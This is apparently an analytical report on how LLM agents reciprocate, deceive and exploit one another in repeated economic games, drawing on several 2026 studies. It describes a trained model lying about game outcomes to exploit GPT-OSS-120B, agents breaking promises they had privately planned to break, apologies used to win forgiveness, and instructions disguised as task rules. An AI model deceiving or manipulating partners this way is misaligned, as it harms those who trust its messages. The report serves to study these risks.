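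The remaining gap may come from items both players value equally. The cooperative program claims five of the ten, while the trained agent may claim all ten, which would give the agent 6.7 and the program 3.3. An agent that did this but otherwise cooperated would earn about 18 points a round more than the program, close to the estimated gap of 17. Two trained agents who both claimed ten would get five each, the same as if they had both claimed five, so self-play would not train the agent to stop. Piche and colleagues could check this by comparing the agent's claims for items both players value equally with its claims for items the partner values more.

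If this explanation is right, the agent has learned a way of dividing shared items that happens to disadvantage the cooperative program, but it still leaves the partner the items that the partner values more. If instead the agent also takes those items when the partner never objects, its cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation. Self-interest would favour that behaviour. Such an agent could still meet the technical definition of a partner, which requires cooperation only with copies of itself, but it would not be reciprocal as this report uses the word.

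The evidence for reciprocity is therefore strongest in the prisoner's dilemma, where the trained agent cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against persistent defectors. In Split No-Comm, it clearly withholds cooperation from defectors but may not fully return the cooperation of a partner who never retaliates. A user might welcome the extra points this earns, but a company that deploys such an agent among more trusting agents should expect it to take more than an equal share.

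## What an opponent can gain through messages

A reciprocator responds to what it believes its partner has done. In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter's program reports both moves after every round, so the players have little to dispute. An opponent gains nothing by talking to a player that only copies the last move. Many real dealings are less clear, and an agent may have to take its partner's word for what an item is worth, what the partner will do next or why a delivery failed. An opponent can then use messages to change the agent's response without making a move that the agent would recognise as a defection.

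### Four kinds of misleading message

| Kind of message | What the agent comes to believe | When the record exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The partner will cooperate this round | As soon as the moves appear |
| False statement about facts or values | The partner's claim is fair | Only if the record contains the true facts and the agent checks them |
| Excuse for a defection | It was an accident, or it won't happen again | After further defections |
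| Instruction posing as part of the task | The user or developer wants different play | Possibly never |

Reciprocity works best against broken promises, because the agent sees the defection and can retaliate in the next round. A false statement can do more harm because the agent may believe its partner made a fair claim and so not retaliate. Excuses exploit the forgiveness that lets two reciprocators recover from real mistakes.

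Disguised instructions are a problem because a language model reads its partner's words in the same text as the rules of the game, and one extra sentence in the rules can make a model that reciprocates defect instead. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral-reward training reduced but did not remove the effect of adversarial role instructions on models' choices in moral scenarios.

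### An opponent trained to exploit a larger model

The best evidence on false statements comes from Piche and colleagues, who trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to get as many points as it could from a much larger one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model's weights stayed fixed. The two played Trust-and-Split, in which players divide ten coins that are worth more to whoever holds the winning rock-paper-scissors hand.

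The learner played badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap between their scores kept widening (scores are averaged over three training runs). The fall in GPT-OSS-120B's score is stronger evidence of exploitation than the rise in the learner's, because Qwen started untrained and could have improved just by learning the game.

The learner's method included misstating whose hand had won. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, then ask GPT-OSS-120B to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although both hands were already known and it could have checked the statement against the ordinary rules of rock-paper-scissors. Its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether the other player might be deceiving it.

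The next table shows how much such a lie could be worth. The figures are average points per round, calculated from the rules, against a partner that always cooperates and believes every message.

| What the opponent does | Opponent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 50 | 50 |
| Always claims all the coins, but is honest about who won | 52.5 | 25 |
| Always claims all the coins and says it won | 55 | 0 |

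An opponent that is greedy but doesn't lie gains 2.5 points a round. If it also lies, it gains another 2.5 and its partner loses its remaining 25. The learner lied only some of the time, so these figures are limits, not the scores it reached.

Models trained in self-play on the same reward told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because a lie helps only when the partner acts on messages, and their partners claimed all the coins whatever they were told.

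If each training step used one batch of 64 games, as the published settings suggest, the learner needed roughly 3,200 games to start exploiting GPT-OSS-120B. An opponent would rarely get that much practice against a deployed agent. But anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B and practise against it in private, and a full training run took about 56 hours on a single high-end chip.

The same pattern appeared with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, which also accepted a false account of which hand wins. The exploitation began after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of the fees (about $300) and limits on how fast they could query the model. A single run shows that a learner can find a way to exploit GPT-5 nano, but not how reliably.

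### Why the same kind of learner cooperated with Advantage Alignment agents

The same kind of learner ended up cooperating when it played against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. This result is an average over eight runs. If the eight opponents included the two agents that became greedy during their own training, the average probably includes two pairs that did not cooperate.

Retaliation could explain the result even if the agent sometimes believes a lie. Suppose the learner has the losing hand and gains 10 points by persuading the agent to give up all ten coins. The game then reveals both hands and both claims, and the agent claims everything in the next round. If the learner has the winning hand in that round, it gets 50 points instead of 100. If it has the losing hand, it loses nothing, because it would have got nothing by cooperating. The learner therefore gains 10 points from the lie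 but loses 25 on average in the next round, so lying benefits it only in the last round.

GPT-OSS-120B could see the same record but apparently did not retaliate enough to make lying unprofitable. This may be because it still accepted that scissors beat rock when it read the record, which would have made the division look fair.

This experiment doesn't show whether the Advantage Alignment agents recognise lies. The learner may rarely have lied, because cooperating already earned it nearly as much. A direct test would be to send these agents the messages that worked on GPT-OSS-120B and see how many coins they claim.

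The comparison has other limits:

- Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort. With more time to think, either might have noticed that the claim was false.
- Each player sent only one message per round. A longer exchange would give a liar more chances to persuade, but would also let the agent question a claim before acting on it.
- The game revealed the hands after every round, and retaliation depends on this. In an ordinary negotiation, neither side may ever learn what the deal was worth to the other.
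- The Advantage Alignment agents had trained on this very game, while GPT-OSS-120B met it with only a prompt. Nobody has shown that the protection carries over to a different negotiation.

Familiarity with the game can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Qwen trained on joint payoff was just as familiar with the game and still lost heavily to a greedy opponent. Reciprocity seems to matter too, but a fair comparison between prompted and trained reciprocity would need a prompted reciprocator as the target. GPT-OSS-120B instructed to play tit-for-tat would be a good choice. Piche and colleagues wrote a tit-for-tat prompt for this game that counts lying about one's hand as a defection, but they report using it only with the untrained Qwen.

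The defence may also be hard to reproduce. Piche and colleagues applied the same training to another small model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, without adjusting the settings. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's answers became malformed.

### Promises before a move

Models often depart from announced moves. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six single-round games. They showed each model a set of public announcements, including one attributed to that model, and then asked for its real move. The models departed from the announcement attributed to them in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

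That figure is only slightly below the rate expected if models ignored their announcements and every announcement came up equally often. Three of the games have two possible moves and three have six, so such models would depart from their announcements half the time in the two-move games and five sixths of the time in the others, or about two thirds on average. The announcements were also assigned to the models, so the result is better evidence that an assigned promise has little effect on a model than that models set out to deceive. This fits the study's finding that most models usually broke the promise without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so.

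*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, let models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn, and chose its real move after seeing all the announcements. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but did so 62 per cent of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. In the games with the most broken promises, agents had already included over 90 per cent of the breaches in their private plans. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included separate questions about what the agent intended to do and what it would say, and an instruction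 to maximise its own outcome.

The clearest losses occurred in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. In the first round, a group of Claude agents promised to order the cheap meal and broke every promise. They broke 6 per cent of their promises in the second round and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises in nearly every round.

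Greater honesty did not necessarily mean more cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, both soon stopped promising to order the cheap meal and truthfully said they would order the expensive one. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoff stayed at 2.

A single Llama agent did much worse in mixed groups, averaging 0.82 points with four GPT-5.2 agents, who got 2.37 each, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, who got 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues attribute this to conflicting conventions, with Llama acting as if announcements are binding and the other models treating them as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect scores or commit the sender to anything.

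The payoffs suggest that Llama cooperated much less with the other models than with copies of itself, though still too often to protect itself. With four copies of itself, it ordered the cheap meal in about 99 per cent of rounds. If the other four players always ordered the expensive meal, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude.

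It is also doubtful that the announcements caused Llama's loss. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive meal and then nearly all ordered the cheap one, which a model that followed other agents' announcements would not do. Llama also lost more to Claude than to GPT-5.2, although Claude broke far fewer promises in all-Claude groups than GPT-5.2 did in its own. Llama may tend to order the cheap meal whatever other agents announce. All 126 versions of the experiment included announcements, and a version without them would show how much of Llama's loss they cause.

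### Apologies after a defection

An opponent that can excuse its defections may get away with more of them. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied apologies between two copies of the same model in the prisoner's dilemma. They told both copies how the last round had supposedly gone and let each decide whether to apologise in up to 30 words. They then showed each copy the other's message and asked both for their next move.

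The table shows how often each player cooperated after one had exploited the other and then apologised.

| Model | Player who apologised | Player who had been exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

These victims were far more forgiving than the models that Pal and colleagues questioned without any messages, four of which never cooperated immediately after a partner had exploited them. The apology may not be the reason, because the models and prompts also differ. Claude's victims provide a closer comparison: they cooperated 76 per cent of the time after an apology and 46 per cent without one. But Claude chose when to apologise. When the prompt described an earlier round, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised in that round, and 23 per cent if only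 Claude had. A friendlier history might therefore have produced both the apology and the forgiveness. Inserting apologies at random would separate the effect of the apology from that of the history.

If apologies do cause this much forgiveness, an opponent could profit by defecting and apologising. The limit on how often generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive applies here too. Ufeoshi and colleagues used three sets of penalties, which give limits of two thirds, three quarters and zero. The last limit is zero because a defection gains 5 points and certain retaliation takes away exactly 5, so any chance of forgiveness makes defecting profitable. Claude's cooperation rate of 76 per cent is above all three limits, while GPT-5.5's 66 per cent is just under the two-thirds limit. The comparison is rough because these rates combine all three sets. The experiment also ended after one more move, so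 it doesn't show whether a second or third apology would work as well.

An agent could protect itself by accepting an apology only when it comes with enough compensation to cancel the gain from defecting. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising player take over some of the other's penalty points. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5.5 did this in 29 of 30 trials. It took over 4.4 points on average, more than the 2 points gained by defecting under two of the three sets of penalties. Gemini offered compensation in only 8 trials. In all 37 cases with compensation, both players then cooperated.

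Compensation was not associated with forgiveness in the other two models. Mistral offered it in all 30 trials, and its partner cooperated in one. Claude's apologies led to mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials when it offered compensation and in 9 of 16 when it didn't. The transfers didn't affect any later score, so they may have influenced the models less than transfers that did.

A conciliatory message before a defection is sometimes a mistake rather than a deliberate lie. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A, which was the option for defecting, and both chose it. The partner may not be able to tell a muddled message from a dishonest one, but it doesn't need to if it judges the sender by its moves.

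### What an agent loses by ignoring messages

An agent could avoid all of this by ignoring its partner's messages, but some cooperation depends on them. In Trust-and-Split, two players who ignored messages would not know who had won and would do no better than two greedy players.

Messages can also help in games where neither player has private information. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games with copies of themselves, with and without a one-sentence message from each player before every move. In all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the rate of cooperative moves by 18 to 23 percentage points and each player's average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round.

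Much of this improvement came from the models switching moves less often. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move after 85 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B after 95 per cent. Across the four games, the two copies often switched together, cooperating in one round and defecting in the next, which two tit-for-tat players would never do. With messages, the switching rates in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 13 per cent for Qwen and 24 per cent for Granite, but a model can switch less without reciprocating.

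The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. In Qwen, a real message from the partner reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7. In Falcon 3 7B, unrelated text worked as well as a real message. In all four models, the difference in effect between a selfish message and a friendly one also depended on whether the partner had just cooperated.

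Cooperation was also common in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), where small models with assigned personalities talked to GPT-4.1 mini before each of 15 moves. Both players cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Every game included conversation, so these results don't show that talking caused the cooperation.

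In that experiment, Ministral, one of the small models, often accidentally included its decision at the end of its message, so GPT-4.1 mini could see Ministral's planned move before choosing its own. When Ministral announced that it would cooperate, GPT-4.1 mini could have earned 5 points instead of 3 by defecting, yet the least common outcome across the whole experiment was GPT-4.1 mini exploiting its partner. Leon and colleagues had not trained GPT-4.1 mini to win points, whereas the learner that exploited GPT-OSS-120B had been trained to do so. Tests in which prompted models talk to each other therefore probably understate what a determined opponent could gain.
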